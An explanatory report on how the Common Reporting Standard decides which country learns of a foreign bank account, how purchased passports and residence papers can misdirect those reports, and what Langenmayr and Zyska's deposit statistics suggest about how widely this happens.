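# Golden passports, residence certificates and disclosure rules against avoidance of the Common Reporting Standard

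## How the Common Reporting Standard decides which country is told about an account

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), banks and other financial institutions identify the accounts of foreign tax residents, and tax authorities exchange the details every year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, developed the standard with the G20 countries and adopted it in 2014. The first exchanges followed in 2017. The aim is to stop people from hiding money abroad from the country that taxes them. Owning a foreign account is legal, but the owner has to declare the income at home. Before the CRS, a tax authority could usually learn of an undeclared account only by sending the foreign authority a request with grounds for suspicion. In those years, more than 90 per cent of offshore financial wealth escaped the tax authorities, according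 to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026).

According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), tax authorities exchanged data on over 171 million accounts worth nearly 13 trillion euros in 2024, and 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging by late 2025. They are called jurisdictions rather than countries because places such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands take part in their own right. The United States does not take part and runs its own system under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign banks report the accounts of American customers to the US tax authority.

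Reporting an account helps only if the report reaches the right country. Some people have used purchased passports and residence papers to have it sent elsewhere. In 2018 the OECD responded with a list of risky schemes, along with model rules that require advisers to disclose avoidance arrangements. Both the abuse and the remedies concern the step where a bank determines where its customer is tax resident.

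### Citizenship, the right to reside and tax residence

Ines, an invented customer, is a citizen of Brazil. She has a valid permit to live in Uruguay, which she obtained years ago and no longer uses. She lives and works in Madrid, and Spanish law makes her liable to tax as a resident. In March 2026 she opens a savings account with a bank in London.

Of these countries, only Spain should be told about the account. Brazil gave Ines her passport and Uruguay gave her permission to live there, but neither fact makes her taxable as a resident. She needs permission to live in Spain too, but that is separate from her tax status. Citizenship generally doesn't matter, but because of FATCA, British banks also ask new customers whether they are US citizens.

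The commentary to the CRS, which the OECD amended in 2023 in its *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, describes tax residence in general terms. A person is normally tax resident in a country if, under its laws, they pay or should be paying tax there because of domicile, residence or a similar tie, and not only on income that arises there. Because this includes people who should be paying tax but aren't, someone who has never filed a Spanish tax return can still be tax resident in Spain.

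Each country sets its own test for tax residence, so two countries can claim the same person. If Ines also spent much of the year at a house in Italy, Italian law might make her resident there as well. Tax treaties contain tie-breaker rules that give one country preference, and under the original CRS she could rely on them to name a single country to her bank. Under the amended CRS, customers whom the bank documents or re-documents once the new rules apply must declare every country of tax residence, and the bank must report the account for each one that exchanges data. These customers, who might prefer one country to the other, therefore no longer decide how the tie-breaker rules apply when they declare their residence to the bank.

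According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), 84 of 124 jurisdictions plan to make their first exchanges under the amended rules in 2027, with data for 2026. The other 40 plan to start one to three years later.

### From the application form to the foreign tax office

The London bank first checks Ines's identity, as anti-money-laundering law requires anyway, using her Brazilian passport and proof of her Madrid address. Neither document settles where she is taxable, so the bank needs a self-certification, her signed statement listing every country in which she is tax resident. The statement also gives her name, address and date of birth, and her tax identification number for each country to which the bank may have to report.

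A bank may fill in much of the form from its own records, but the customer, not the bank, must supply the country of tax residence under *IEIM403140*, a page in the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC. In an example in HMRC's *IEIM403160*, an online applicant simply enters the information and ticks a box to affirm that it is correct.

The bank should have the statement on the day the account opens. In a few situations it cannot, for instance when an investor buys shares in an investment trust from another investor and the trust finds out afterwards. It then has up to 90 days to get the statement. If the statement is still missing after that, HMRC has the bank report the account to whichever countries its files suggest the holder is tax resident in. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) does not regard such reporting as strong enough. The ATO's *Obtaining valid self-certifications for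 all new accounts* says that a bank that wants to be safe from penalties should block all transactions or close the account.

The bank must then check whether the statement is reasonable. Under the CRS, whose original text is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014), the bank must compare the statement with the information it gathered when it opened the account, including the identity documents. The bank may not rely on a statement that it knows, or has reason to know, is incorrect. It has "reason to know" if a reasonably prudent person in its position would question the statement, or if something in its files conflicts with it.

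Suppose Ines writes "Uruguay" on the form and gives her Madrid address. Because the two conflict, the bank has to obtain either a new statement or a reasonable explanation, with documents where appropriate. The OECD commentary gives the example of a diplomat whose address is outside her declared country of tax residence and who shows her diplomatic passport to explain why. Students and cross-border workers can have equally good reasons for a mismatch. A customer also has to give an explanation if she claims to be tax resident nowhere while the bank has an address for her on file, or if she leaves out the tax number of a country that issues numbers to all its tax residents.

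This is a fairly modest test of whether the statement is consistent with the bank's own file. The CRS does not require the bank to ask the Spanish or Uruguayan tax authority whether Ines is registered there, or even to check that a tax number has the right format. Once the statement has passed, it remains valid until the bank learns something that casts doubt on it, such as a change of address.

After the end of the year, the bank reports the account to its own tax authority, in this case HMRC. The table shows what the report contains and where the bank gets each item for a new account like Ines's.

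| Item in the report | Where the bank gets it |
|---|---|
| Name, address, date of birth | The self-certification, which the bank compares with the identity documents |
| Each country of tax residence, with the tax identification number | The self-certification |
| Account number, name and identifying number of the bank | The bank's records |
| Balance or value at the end of the year, or the fact that the account closed | The bank's records |
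| Interest; for accounts that hold securities, also dividends, other income and gross proceeds of sales | The bank's records |
| Under the amended CRS: type of account, whether it is new or old, whether it is joint, and whether the bank has a valid self-certification | The bank's records |

If a company or trust holds the account, the bank may also have to report the person who ultimately controls that company or trust, known as the controlling person.

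The report does not give the origin of the deposits, and it does not list individual payments or the people who sent or received them. The balance is for a single day, so an account that held two million euros in June and nothing on 31 December shows a balance of zero, along with any interest the money earned. If Ines closes the account during the year, the bank reports the closure but need not say how much was in it. The report also leaves out citizenship and residence permits, so Spain would learn that Ines has an account in London but not which passport she used to open it.

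HMRC then sends the data to Spain through the Common Transmission System, which all participating jurisdictions use. The Global Forum, the international body that monitors the CRS, manages the system. The legal basis is usually a multilateral convention on tax assistance and an agreement between the tax authorities on what they will send and when. The OECD's model agreement allows nine months from the end of the year, so Spain should have the 2026 figures for Ines by the end of September 2027. If she had declared tax residence in Italy as well, the Italian authority would also receive them.

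### Accounts that already existed

When a country adopted the CRS, its banks already had customers who had never signed a self-certification. For these the bank works from its files. With a smaller account it may rely on a current home address, provided that documents support it. Otherwise it searches its electronic records for signs of residence abroad, which the OECD text calls "indicia":

- a record that the customer is resident in another country
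- a postal or home address there
- a telephone number there, and none in the bank's own country
- for accounts other than deposit accounts, a standing instruction to send money to an account there
- a power of attorney for somebody with an address there
- an instruction to hold mail, or a "care of" address there, if the bank has no other address

For larger accounts, the bank must also search paper files if its databases are incomplete, and must report the account if the employee who looks after the customer actually knows that the customer is resident abroad.

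A single address or telephone number in a country can be enough for the bank to treat the customer as tax resident there, and if the signs point to three countries, it reports to all three. The starting presumption is therefore against the customer, the reverse of the position with a new account. The customer can usually rebut this presumption with a supporting document and a self-certification that omits the country.

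### Countries that send data and receive none

A country that wants data under the CRS must be able to send data in return. Parrinello reports criticism that this shuts out poorer states, which may lack the means to collect the information and keep it secure. But a country can send data to its partners and decline to receive any, because participants agree to supply only partners that want data and can keep it confidential.

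Tax authorities therefore keep two lists, one of "participating" jurisdictions, which supply data, and one of "reportable" jurisdictions, which receive it. For example, Anguilla, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands all appear in the Ghana Revenue Authority's *List of Participating Jurisdictions under the CRS MCAA* (2025), but none of them appears in its *List of Reportable Jurisdictions for the 2026 CRS Exchanges* (2026). The lists do not include reasons, and a jurisdiction can also be absent from the second because it has not satisfied the confidentiality checks, so absence alone does not prove that all five chose not to receive data.

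Some jurisdictions choose not to receive account data. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, calls this choice "voluntary secrecy" and in June 2026 named Kuwait and Nauru among those that make it. A government can also have a practical reason for the choice. Of the 141 jurisdictions that the group assesses, 17 have no personal income tax. A government without an income tax has no tax returns to compare the data with, and it would have to pass a data security assessment to receive files it could not use.

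Andres Knobel, who writes for the Tax Justice Network, explained in March 2018 that a customer whom the bank takes to be resident in such a country becomes "non-reportable", whatever the motive. He said the bank does not even collect the information for the CRS, and no tax authority receives it. That is slightly too strong for Britain, where HMRC's *IEIM403120* tells banks to identify every customer's country of tax residence, whether or not it is reportable, and keep the record for five years. But a foreign tax authority cannot use that record if it does not know the account exists.

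### The customer names the country

The bank takes the balance and the interest in the report from its own books, which Ines cannot change, but it has to ask her for her country of tax residence. If she wants to hide the account from Spain, she is the person who gains most from a wrong answer.

Without forging anything, she could open the account with her Uruguayan papers and an address in Montevideo, name Uruguay as her country of tax residence and not mention Spain. If she could also supply a Uruguayan tax number, the reasonableness test would reveal no conflict in the file. HMRC would then accurately report her balance to Uruguay.

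Spain would have little chance of noticing. The model agreement provides for one tax authority to notify another when it has reason to believe that a report is wrong or incomplete, but Spain would first need some other hint that the account existed. The available figures on data quality do not reveal such cases either. Parrinello cites tax authorities that match between 82 and 96 per cent of the accounts that individuals hold directly. That is a good result, but it covers only the reports that a tax authority receives, so Spain's figure would leave out an account reported to Uruguay.

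Ines happened to have her permit already, but other people can buy one, or buy a passport. The OECD warns that documents from these investment schemes can be used to misrepresent tax residence, so it expects banks to question customers further if they rely on the riskier schemes.

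## How a purchased passport or residence certificate sends the report to the wrong country

*Escaping the Exchange of Information* (Langenmayr and Zyska, 2021) illustrates the method with a fictional French woman who keeps money in a Cayman Islands bank and does not declare the interest in France. From 2009 the two governments exchanged tax information only on request, and she was certain the French authorities knew of no reason to ask about her. In 2016 she realises that both have joined the CRS, so France will probably learn of her account.

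She pays $100,000 for citizenship of St Lucia, a small Caribbean state with a citizenship by investment (CBI) scheme, which grants a "golden passport" in return for a payment or investment. With the passport she opens another account in the Cayman Islands and ticks a box saying she is tax resident in St Lucia. She moves the money across and closes the old account. She still lives in France and still owes French tax on the interest.

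The new account matters as much as the passport. The bank probably has a French address or telephone number on file for her old account, which could be enough to trigger a report to France. For the new account, the bank starts from her own statement. She also has to switch before the bank identifies the old account as French, because after that it should still report the closure to France.

### Who learns what

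The Cayman bank has a genuine passport and a signed statement that matches it. It reports the account as held by a St Lucian resident, so the Cayman tax authority sends the report to St Lucia, and France receives no report of the new account.

St Lucia, which began to receive CRS data in 2018, receives her name, the balance and the interest. It does not tax the interest because, as Langenmayr and Zyska explain, it taxes only people who have a permanent home on the island or spend more than 183 days a year there, and she does neither. Her $100,000 made her a citizen but not a tax resident, so her statement to the bank wrongly gave St Lucia as her tax residence and omitted France.

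A St Lucian official who looked her up might notice that she has never filed a tax return. But the official would have no tax to collect, and unless she gave the bank her French address, nothing in the report would indicate that France has a claim to tax her. The CRS has no procedure for St Lucia to pass the report on to France, and a government that sells citizenship would probably lose customers if it started informing on them.

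Tax Justice Network's *Fake residency the yawning loophole the OECD must close* (2015) described this trick two years before the first CRS exchanges. A reader commented that it could not work because an Australian resident with a Swiss account who bought residence in Dominica would still be resident in Australia under Australian law, and the CRS would still require a report to Australia. The reader was right about the law, but the trick can still work because the bank has to rely largely on what the customer tells it. *Tax aspects of citizenship by investment* (Christians and Haslehner, 2026) similarly distinguishes tax liability, which rarely depends on citizenship, from enforcement, which a purchased citizenship can frustrate through self-certification.

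### Choosing the wrong country

Falsely claiming to live in another country saves tax only if that country doesn't tax the money. Knobel and Heitmüller (2018) point out in *Citizenship and Residency by Investment Schemes* that it makes little sense to pretend to live in a country that taxes its residents on their worldwide income, since the pretender could owe just as much there. A country with no income tax is much more useful. According to Tax Justice Network's *Indicator deep dive golden visas* (2026), 15 of the 17 jurisdictions without a personal income tax offer some kind of residence or citizenship for investment.

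It is even better for the evader to claim residence in a country that chooses not to receive CRS data, because then no foreign authority receives a report. Surak (2024), in *The Misuse of Citizenship and Residence by Investment*, inferred from the OECD's record of active exchange relationships that Dominica and Vanuatu, which both sell citizenship, were probably among these countries. A country outside the CRS would also work, although Knobel and Heitmüller see a small remaining risk. Many banks collect data on all their foreign customers so that they needn't start again each time another country joins. In some places they give these data to their own tax authority, which stores them until it has an agreement with the country concerned. In the meantime, an official could tip off another government.

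The Tax Justice Network warns that the problem now extends to crypto-assets. A parallel OECD standard for reporting them takes effect in 2026, and it also uses the owner's recorded country of residence to determine which country gets the data.

### Passports, permits and tax certificates

A passport or residence permit does not determine where someone is taxable, but banks still give both weight. Knobel and Heitmüller explain that many countries have no income tax and therefore no concept of tax residence, so the CRS accepts ordinary evidence of residence, including passports, identity cards, residence certificates and utility bills. This assumes that people are generally taxable where they live.

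A purchased passport is useful because banks ask for a passport anyway. Langenmayr and Zyska looked at how to open accounts online in tax havens and found that banks usually checked citizenship by video but only asked applicants to tick a box about tax residence. Clerides, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers and Effects of Residence and Citizenship by Investment*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argue that a passport also reassures a bank more than a permit does. A responsible bank knows that a permit does not establish tax residence and will investigate further, but it is less likely to do so if the customer shows a passport from the bank's own country. US citizens have an additional motive because FATCA depends on citizenship, and a bank that sees only the new passport may never find out that the customer is American.

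The customer's home country may not know about the passport. Most OECD members allow dual citizenship. Langenmayr and Zyska note that where a country forbids it, the first penalty for a secret second passport is usually just a fine, though in China the holder loses Chinese citizenship.

One weakness is that the passport gives the place of birth. Surak checked 14 countries that had approved investor citizens between 2014 and 2023, and all of them print it. A bank employee in the Cayman Islands could see that this St Lucian was born in Lyon, for example. That might prompt a question, but birthplace is not among the signs of foreign residence that the CRS requires banks to search for, and many honest people live outside the country where they were born.

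Residence by investment (RBI) schemes, or "golden visas", grant only the right to live in a country. But Surak thinks the best document for avoiding the CRS is a residence permit of any kind from the country where the bank is. If a customer with a Turkish passport walks into a London bank and claims to be tax resident in Malta, the bank will probably be suspicious. If the same customer has a British work permit and a rental agreement, the bank will probably treat them as a British tax resident, which leaves it no foreign country to report to. Surak finds that once banks have found one tax residence, they often stop looking for others.

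By Knobel and Heitmüller's reasoning, buying residence in the bank's own country only helps if that country taxes lightly, so the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a better choice than London. Surak estimates that the UAE had granted 250,000 golden visas by the end of 2023, possibly more than 80 per cent of all such approvals worldwide. A visa holder can open an account in the UAE and move money through the bank's foreign branches.

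A tax residence certificate is harder for a bank to question, because a tax authority issues it to certify tax residence. Suppose the French woman spends enough time in Cyprus to obtain a genuine Cypriot certificate. According to Surak, a few weeks can be enough if she intends to make Cyprus her tax residence. She can then truthfully tell the bank that she is tax resident in Cyprus and give it a real Cypriot tax number. Her only lie is leaving out France, where she is also tax resident, and the certificate doesn't show this because it covers only Cyprus. The OECD's 2018 disclosure rules therefore also cover certificates used this way.

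Surak also writes that the UAE issues a tax residence certificate to anyone who spends one day there every six months. She cites no rule for this, and the one-day visit may be a condition for keeping a residence permit rather than for getting the certificate.

| Document | What it proves | What the customer must still make up or hide | What could expose her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased passport | Citizenship | An address and tax residence in the new country; her real tax residence | Birthplace, a French address or telephone number, no tax number |
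| Residence permit | Permission to live in a country | That she actually lives there; her real tax residence | No lease or utility bill, long absences |
| Tax residence certificate | Tax residence in one country | Her other tax residence | A home, family or business in the other country |

Some of these clues may already be in the bank's files. If the French woman opens the new account at her old bank, someone may connect it with the French address. At a different bank, the transfer comes from an account in her own name, and an employee who asks where her wealth came from may hear about a company in Lyon that she still runs. The tax number can also be a problem, since citizenship does not automatically come with one. She might be able to apply for a number, and Surak says the bank's compliance department then decides whether to accept it as proof of tax residence or look for others.

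Surak reports that some banks demand several kinds of evidence of residence and ask questions designed to catch liars. Others accept a passport and a utility bill, even if the documents have expired.

### When the move is real

Suppose the French woman sells her home, moves to St Lucia and spends most of the year there. If she is also no longer tax resident in France, the same passport and ticked box produce a correct report. St Lucia is the right country to receive it, and may choose not to tax her interest. She isn't hiding anything from France, though France may charge an exit tax when she leaves and can still tax income that arises there.

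The bank would see almost identical papers in both cases, so it matters why people buy these documents. Clerides and colleagues try to infer this from the schemes' terms. They sort schemes by how heavily the country taxes buyers and how much time buyers must spend there. If taxes are low and the buyer hardly needs to visit, the scheme facilitates evasion. If taxes are low but the buyer has to live there, it attracts people who really migrate for tax reasons. Schemes in high-tax countries don't help buyers escape tax, so they appeal to people who want to settle there or, if they needn't settle, to travel more easily or have a refuge.

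The IMF paper also argues that people who obtain residence without moving are "virtually always" motivated by tax. That seems too strong, since the paper also says that a permit from a high-tax country can give the holder somewhere safe to go if they have to leave home. The motives for buying citizenship are more mixed, because a passport is useful even to people who pay all their taxes. Surak, drawing on nine years of fieldwork in 19 countries, reports that buyers mainly want visa-free travel and insurance against trouble at home.

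It is also unclear how far low-tax countries dominate the supply. Clerides and colleagues found no evidence that low-tax countries are more likely to adopt either kind of scheme. Using data from 1960 to 2023, Džankić, Seyfettinoglu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Archipelago Capitalism of Citizenship-By-Investment* that tax havens are more likely to sell citizenship. The two results needn't conflict, because a country can be a tax haven for foreigners without having low income tax rates for everyone. Neither result shows what buyers do with their passports.

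### When a passport is worth the price

Langenmayr and Zyska treat the purchase as a calculation by someone who is already evading tax and cares only about the average outcome. Their model has five quantities:

- c is the price of citizenship.
- pH is the probability that the home country detects the evasion when exchange works.
- pL is the lower probability when there is no exchange, or when a passport has diverted the report.
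- F is what a detected evader pays, as a multiple of the evaded tax.
- t is the tax rate on capital income.

If the evader's yearly capital income is y, the evaded tax is t × y. The passport lowers the expected payment by (pH − pL) × F × t × y, and buying it makes sense if that is more than c. In other words, the evader buys if

y > c / ((pH − pL) × F × t)

As an invented example, suppose a passport costs $100,000 and lowers the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.05, the tax rate is 25 per cent, and an evader who is caught pays 1.5 times the tax. The passport then saves 0.45 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 17 cents, for each dollar of capital income, so it is worth buying for someone whose capital income is above about $593,000 a year. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, earning that much would take almost $15 million in the bank.

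This calculation compares the whole price with one year's savings, but most passports are valid for ten years. Spread over ten years, the price is $10,000 a year, and the threshold drops to about $59,000, or $1.5 million in the bank. This ignores interest on the price and assumes that the passport keeps fooling the bank. The passport could therefore appeal to a few very rich people or to a much larger group, depending on how long they expect it to work.

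The table changes one input at a time and again sets the full price against one year. The probabilities are still invented, but the $250,000 is the minimum price Clerides and colleagues list for St Lucia in 2024.

| Change to the example | Yearly capital income above which the passport pays |
|---|---|
| No change | $593,000 |
| Exchange happens only on request, so pH is 0.2 | $1.78 million |
| Banks question passport holders more closely, so their risk of detection is 0.3 | $1.33 million |
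| The passport costs $250,000 | $1.48 million |
| The buyer would pay $70,000 for easier travel alone | $178,000 |

Without information exchange, pH would equal pL and nobody would buy a passport to hide an account. When exchange improves, pH rises, the threshold falls and more evaders have a reason to buy one. So a government that joins the CRS and catches more ordinary evaders also increases the demand for false residence. Langenmayr and Zyska therefore expect the CRS to make golden passports more attractive than exchange on request did.

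Leaving aside the bank's fee for hiding the account, this effect would stop in the example once the probability of detection exceeded two thirds. The model assumes that pH × F is less than 1 (it is 0.75 in the example), which means that evasion without a passport still pays on average. Above two thirds, evaders without a passport would do better to pay their tax. Paying the tax would then be the alternative to buying a passport, so the threshold would stay at about $432,000 however good the exchange became.

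Langenmayr and Zyska also model how the sellers set their prices. The tax haven charges a fee for hiding accounts and lowers it when detection becomes more likely, while the country that sells citizenship chooses the price that earns it the most. Under these assumptions, better information exchange doesn't reduce the number of evaders. The home country gains because it collects more in fines, and golden passports take away part of that gain. They can even prevent an exchange agreement, because a home country that gains less from one can offer the haven less in return. The result about the number of evaders depends on the haven cutting its fee by just enough to keep its customers, which a real bank might not do.

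The formula can also be used to judge remedies. On the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, Langenmayr and Zyska suggest that selling countries inform the buyer's country of origin, that banks ask for proof of tax residence in addition to the passport, and that a letter in the passport number show that the holder bought citizenship. Each measure would make detection more likely specifically for holders of purchased passports. This would raise the threshold, whereas better information exchange in general lowers it.

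### Easier routes than a golden passport

In the model, a passport is assumed to bring the risk of detection all the way back to pL. Surak disagrees. She thinks it is misleading to say that CBI schemes let people escape the exchange of information, because the scheme only supplies a document and the outcome depends on the bank. Her interviews turned up people who had bought citizenship or residence more than once to try to avoid the CRS, but her later fieldwork suggested that this did not always work. Langenmayr and Zyska agree that reporting depends on tax residence, so the dispute is about how often banks accept the passport as proof of it.

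People who only want to keep an account out of the CRS have cheaper options. The simplest is to open the account in the United States, which does not take part. Surak calls this the "US solution", and it requires neither a new passport nor a false statement about residence.

Other residence permits can serve the same purpose as a golden visa. In 2015 the Tax Justice Network quoted an advertisement for UAE residence through a company that did not need to do any real business. According to the advertisement, this required a couple of thousand dollars and a couple of visits to Dubai each year. If such a permit reduced detection as much as the passport in the example, it would be worth $2,000 to anyone with more than about $12,000 a year in capital income. Banks are more likely to question a permit, so the true income threshold would be higher, but probably still far below that for a St Lucian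 passport.

Surak describes a similar market in Singapore, where people pay a local firm to employ them, receive a residence permit and can then open a bank account fairly easily. In August 2023 the Singaporean police arrested ten people from the Chinese province of Fujian in a money-laundering case involving more than $2 billion in assets. They had passports from countries with CBI schemes, including Cambodia and Vanuatu, but had obtained residence in Singapore by setting up businesses. Although the case was about laundering rather than the CRS, it shows that wealthy people can get useful residence papers without a golden visa.

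Some methods are illegal. Surak reports that corrupt officials sell backdated entry and exit stamps, which can make someone appear to have spent enough time in a country to be tax resident there. Criminals also sell photographs of people holding their passports next to their faces, which may satisfy an online bank that checks identity only through images. A buyer who uses such material risks a bank recognising it as false, whereas a golden passport is genuine.

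Digital nomad visas, a newer possibility, let people live in a country while working remotely, usually for an employer or clients elsewhere. In *Citizenship/Residence by Investment and Digital Nomad Visas*, Casi-Eberhard, Mardan and Stage (2023) counted more than 40 countries that offer them, half of them tax havens. They are mainly concerned about legal avoidance, but they think the visas can also help people evade tax, much as golden passports and golden visas do. A nomad who really moves may owe tax in a different country, but one who stays at home and shows the visa to a foreign bank is doing what the French woman did with her passport.

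## How much the schemes are used to avoid reporting

When the French woman moves her money to the new account, it counts as a St Lucian deposit in the Cayman Islands instead of a French one. That change can show up in banking statistics, although nobody outside the bank sees the account. If many people do the same, the statistics should show deposits in tax havens from passport-selling countries rising some time after the sales begin.

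Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in tax havens from six countries with golden passport schemes rose by about half compared with deposits from elsewhere. This is the main statistical evidence that evaders use the schemes on any scale, but it is indirect. Two other teams that used different data or compared different countries found less.

### Deposits from six countries that sell passports

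The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes quarterly figures on foreign deposits, such as how much residents of Malta held in Swiss banks in early 2018. Langenmayr and Zyska used the figures for 2010 to 2018, excluding money that belongs to other banks. The deposits come from about 200 places and are held in 30 countries. Langenmayr and Zyska class ten of these countries as tax havens: Austria, Belgium, Chile, Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg, Macao and Switzerland. The data do not cover the Cayman Islands, so the French woman's deposits would not appear in them.

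The six passport sellers are Cyprus, Dominica, Grenada, Malta, St Lucia and Vanuatu. The OECD listed all their schemes as high-risk in 2018. It also listed Antigua and Barbuda and St Kitts and Nevis, but the BIS publishes no deposit figures for those two. Cyprus, Dominica and Vanuatu already sold passports before reforms made buying them much easier, so Langenmayr and Zyska treat each country's reform as the start of its scheme. Cyprus, for instance, cut its minimum investment in May 2013 from as much as €25 million to €2 million.

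If Maltese deposits in Switzerland grow after Malta starts selling passports, Swiss banks may simply be attracting more money from everyone. The test therefore compares the growth of deposits from scheme countries with the growth of deposits from countries that have no scheme. In short form, the regression is

ln(deposits) = α × scheme + controls + pair effect + quarter effect

"Scheme" is 1 if the depositors' country has a golden passport scheme in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The pair effect accounts for anything constant between two countries, such as distance or a shared language, and the quarter effect accounts for changes common to all pairs. The controls include national income, inflation, banking crises, corruption and natural disasters. α is the extra growth that goes with having a scheme, after accounting for these factors.

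The regression uses the logarithm of deposits, so a coefficient of α corresponds to a proportional increase of e^α − 1. With all controls, α is 0.41, which means deposits were about 51 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Four versions of the regression, with different sets of controls, give increases of between 47 and 55 per cent.

The estimate is less exact than that range suggests. The standard error that Langenmayr and Zyska report gives a 95 per cent interval running from an increase of 16 per cent to one of 95 per cent.

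Langenmayr and Zyska then ran the same test on the 20 countries that are not havens. People who buy a passport for travel or business would presumably open accounts in London as well as in Jersey, whereas people hiding money should prefer Jersey. Deposits outside the havens rose by 3 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They call this a relatively precise zero, but the confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of 19 per cent to a rise of 32 per cent, and it overlaps with the interval for havens.

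Langenmayr and Zyska also tested six countries that introduced or reformed high-risk residence by investment schemes: Bahrain, Barbados, Colombia, Panama, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates. Deposits in tax havens from these countries hardly changed. They suggest that a golden visa is less useful than a golden passport because the bank will still ask for a passport, which reveals the customer's original nationality.

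The test may also miss the way people use golden visas. If Surak is right that a residence permit works best at a bank in the country that issued it, the holder of an Emirati visa would keep the money in an Emirati bank. The BIS data do not cover deposits there, and even if they did, a bank that believed the customer lived locally would not count the money as foreign. The data also end less than a year after Bahrain's scheme began.

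One golden visa result raises doubts about the whole method. Deposits in non-havens from the six golden visa countries fell by a statistically significant 24 per cent, and there is no obvious reason why selling residence permits would cause this. Other events must have affected deposits from some of these countries, and could equally have affected deposits from Malta or Dominica.

The numbers above come from the July 2021 version of the study. Langenmayr and Zyska report the same rise in haven deposits in the abstract of the published article (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2023), but do not give its size there.

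### Nine billion dollars and forty thousand passports

Haven deposits from the six countries grew by about $9 billion after the schemes began. This is about a quarter of the countries' combined national income, but only 0.66 per cent of estimated total offshore bank deposits in 2008.

The $9 billion is the increase in dollars, most of which probably comes from the larger economies. The 51 per cent is an average of proportional changes over pairs of countries, so a rise from $1 million to $1.5 million counts for as much as one from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. It is also relative to other countries, whose haven deposits tended to decline, as the two economists mention on Austaxpolicy.

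Whether passport buyers could own the additional haven deposits depends on how many buyers there are, and there is no complete register of them. Langenmayr and Zyska estimate from industry and official figures that about 40,000 people obtained citizenship through the eight high-risk schemes between 2013 and 2018 or 2019. About half of those passports came from St Kitts and Nevis and Antigua and Barbuda, for which there are no deposit data. This leaves roughly 20,000 passports for the six countries in the test, or $450,000 in additional haven deposits per passport.

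Most buyers probably aren't hiding money. Langenmayr points to their other motives in *Business with golden passports*, a KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt notice about the study. If one passport in ten served to hide an account, the average account would need to hold $4.5 million. That is arithmetically possible because offshore money is very concentrated. Langenmayr and Zyska cite research finding that households in the top 0.01 per cent of the wealth distribution own about half of all haven deposits.

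They consider $9 billion a lower bound because the data cover only ten of about 50 havens and leave out securities, accounts in the selling country itself and accounts held through a company elsewhere. These gaps are real, but the figure is a lower bound only if evaders own all of the money. If honest customers or companies own much of it, the hidden amount in these ten havens could be well below $9 billion.

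The number of schemes is even less informative about how much people use them to avoid reporting. Clerides and colleagues found that 11 countries sold citizenship in 2022, and that 44 sold residence, up from about a dozen in the 2000s. The countries that approved the most applicants have high taxes, so their documents are of little use to an evader. Türkiye approved the most for citizenship, with more than 4,000 in 2019, and the United States and Australia approved the most for residence.

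In June 2026 the Tax Justice Network counted 81 jurisdictions, out of 141, that offer citizenship or residence for investment without requiring much physical presence, compared with 73 in 2021. It concluded that golden visas remain one of the main ways for evaders and money launderers to obtain secrecy. However, its indicator scores laws and doesn't measure how many people take advantage of them.

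### Who else could own the money

The BIS figures record the depositor's country as the bank sees it. They don't include names or show whether anyone paid tax on the interest. Langenmayr and Zyska infer evasion because the increase in deposits follows the schemes and occurs only in havens. In the paper, they call this evidence indirect. On Austaxpolicy, they go further and say that the additional deposits belong to people who acquired citizenship to circumvent information exchange, rather than to native citizens or people who really moved.

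Company deposits are the most obvious alternative explanation. The BIS data do not separate companies from people, and a Maltese company with a Swiss account counts as a Maltese depositor, whoever owns it. Langenmayr and Zyska cite an estimate that households own at least half of haven deposits, so companies could own as much as half. The data can also understate use of the schemes. If an evader with a Maltese passport puts a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the BIS counts the deposit as Panamanian.

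The schemes also bring in money. By 2016 passport sales were worth close to 10 per cent of Dominica's national income, according to Clerides and colleagues. The government or property developers may have put some of that money in foreign accounts. The sums are far too small to account for $9 billion, but they could affect the 51 per cent figure, in which Dominica counts for about as much as Malta.

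Much of the increase also cannot be a reaction to actual CRS reports, because four of the six schemes began or were reformed in 2013 or 2014 and the first CRS exchanges took place in 2017. An evader who bought a passport in 2014 was escaping either exchange on request, which rarely caught anyone, or a system that did not yet operate. Some people do plan ahead, however, and by 2014 it was clear that automatic exchange was coming.

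Langenmayr and Zyska also tracked these four countries' haven deposits quarter by quarter, from two years before each scheme started to four years after. Before the schemes started, the deposits moved in line with those of countries without schemes, which supports the comparison. Afterwards, the four countries' deposits rose and kept rising. This would fit a growing number of buyers, and also a growing reason to buy as the CRS approached.

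The increase was already statistically significant in the first quarter after the schemes started. Malta required a year of official residence, so a new Maltese citizen could hardly have opened a Swiss account within three months. Dominica may have been quicker because it only had to reform an existing scheme. Even so, such an early increase suggests that at least some of the money belonged to people other than the new passport holders.

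### What happens without Cyprus or Malta

Cyprus looks like the weakest case. In March 2013, large depositors at its two biggest banks lost much of their money as part of an international rescue, and the passport reform followed within weeks. Anyone with savings in Cyprus then had good reason to keep them abroad, with or without a new passport. The regression controls for financial crises only with a yes-or-no variable for each year, which can hardly capture an event like this.

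Langenmayr and Zyska therefore repeated the test without Cyprus, and then without each of the other sellers. They also tried a shorter list of havens, and compared the sellers only with other tax havens, since all six sellers are havens themselves. The table shows their coefficients converted into percentages.

| Version of the test | Coefficient α | Change in deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, havens | 0.411 | +51% |
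| Same test, countries that are not havens | 0.032 | +3%, not significant |
| Without Austria, Belgium and Chile as havens | 0.326 | +39% |
| Compared only with deposits from other tax havens | 0.509 | +66% |
| Without estimates for missing deposit figures | 0.416 | +52% |
| Without Cyprus | 0.413 | +51% |
| Without Malta | 0.250 | +28% |
| Without Cyprus and Malta | 0.207 | +23%, significant only at the 10% level |
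| Only Dominica, Grenada and St Lucia | 0.233 | +26%, significant only at the 10% level |
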